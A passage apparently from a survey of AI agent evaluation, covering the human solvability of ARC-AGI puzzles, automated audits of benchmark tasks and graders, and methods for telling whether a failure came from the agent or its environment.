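Using human solvers avoids some of these problems, because the organisers can control what the solvers see. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task in the final set was solved by at least two members of the public, working independently and without training. Between two and ten people attempted each task. A second solver makes it less likely that the first was lucky.

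The organisers reached 100 per cent by keeping only puzzles that people had solved. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in the trials, 407 people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, one or more from each candidate puzzle, and succeeded in 62 per cent of the attempts. The organisers left many candidates out of the benchmark. Some of those may also have been solvable, since the lack of a recorded solution does not prove that a puzzle is impossible.

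The same is true of the original ARC puzzles. *H-ARC* (2024) gave each public puzzle to about ten people online, and 98.8 per cent of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. The other 1.2 per cent may still be solvable, because even if one person in five can solve a puzzle, there is an 11 per cent chance that ten people will all fail. Under the three verdicts, these puzzles are therefore undecided rather than unsolvable.

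The fact that people can solve a task doesn't establish whether a model had an equal chance. People needed about 300 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the next benchmark in the series. They looked at coloured squares and had a lifetime of experience with shapes and objects. A model that receives the same grid as rows of digits has the same information in principle, but a person is a very different kind of policy. Human success shows that the puzzle is fair, but not that retraining this model would be enough to solve it.

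### Attributing failures to the agent or its environment

Several projects now try to sort failures by cause automatically. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) uses automated analysis of agents' logs to separate mistakes, such as ignoring instructions, from barriers in the environment, such as a website that requires visitors to prove they are human. The logs also revealed a serious fault in the test software for one version of τ-bench, which had shown agents some of the benchmark's tasks as worked examples.

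The leaderboard also had measurement errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) used public records to identify four errors in agent evaluations, without running any agents. Three affected this leaderboard, and its maintainers reproduced them and added disclosures within five weeks. Such errors are hard to notice because a pass rate alone doesn't show whether it was measured correctly.

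Other projects audit the tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to cross-check instructions, reference solutions and graders. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors confirmed, including some that made tasks unsolvable. A full audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks cost less than 15 dollars.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. An auditing agent judges whether a competent developer who reads only the instruction could reliably pass. If so, it attributes the failure to the tested agent, but if the tests would reject most competent developers' solutions, it attributes the failure to the task. In one example, the agent is told to search a project's history with a particular program, but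 the environment contains neither the program nor the history. This is close to a proof that no agent could follow the instruction.

The audit found major problems in 25.7 per cent of the tasks, ranging from 13.2 per cent in mathematics to 42.2 per cent in tests of AI safety. A language model made these judgements. When people checked 56 of the major findings, 73 per cent were correct by a strict standard and 91 per cent were at least partly correct. The method treats a timeout as the agent's fault if the agent used an inefficient strategy, but not if the time limit made the task infeasible. This distinction matters because many failures on Terminal-Bench are timeouts, and reading the task is often not enough to tell which kind of timeout occurred.

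Once a tester has ruled out the task and the grader as causes, they still have to find the agent's bad decision. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) discusses how to find the point at which a failure became inevitable, which is the same as the point of no return. One system it describes, AgentRx, has a language model write conditions that a correct run should meet, checks every step against them and passes the results to a judge. *Aegis* (2025) instead places each failure at the first subtask that the agent did not complete, leaving out mistakes that the agent corrected without affecting the result. The researchers located 142 failures this way.

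A broken condition or a failed subtask does not show that success had become impossible. The agent might still have been able to recover, in which case the decisive mistake came later. To test this, a developer could restore the files and software to their state at the suspected step and let several other agents continue from there with the same tools and remaining time. If one of them completes the task and the grader correctly accepts its work, the failure was still avoidable at that step.
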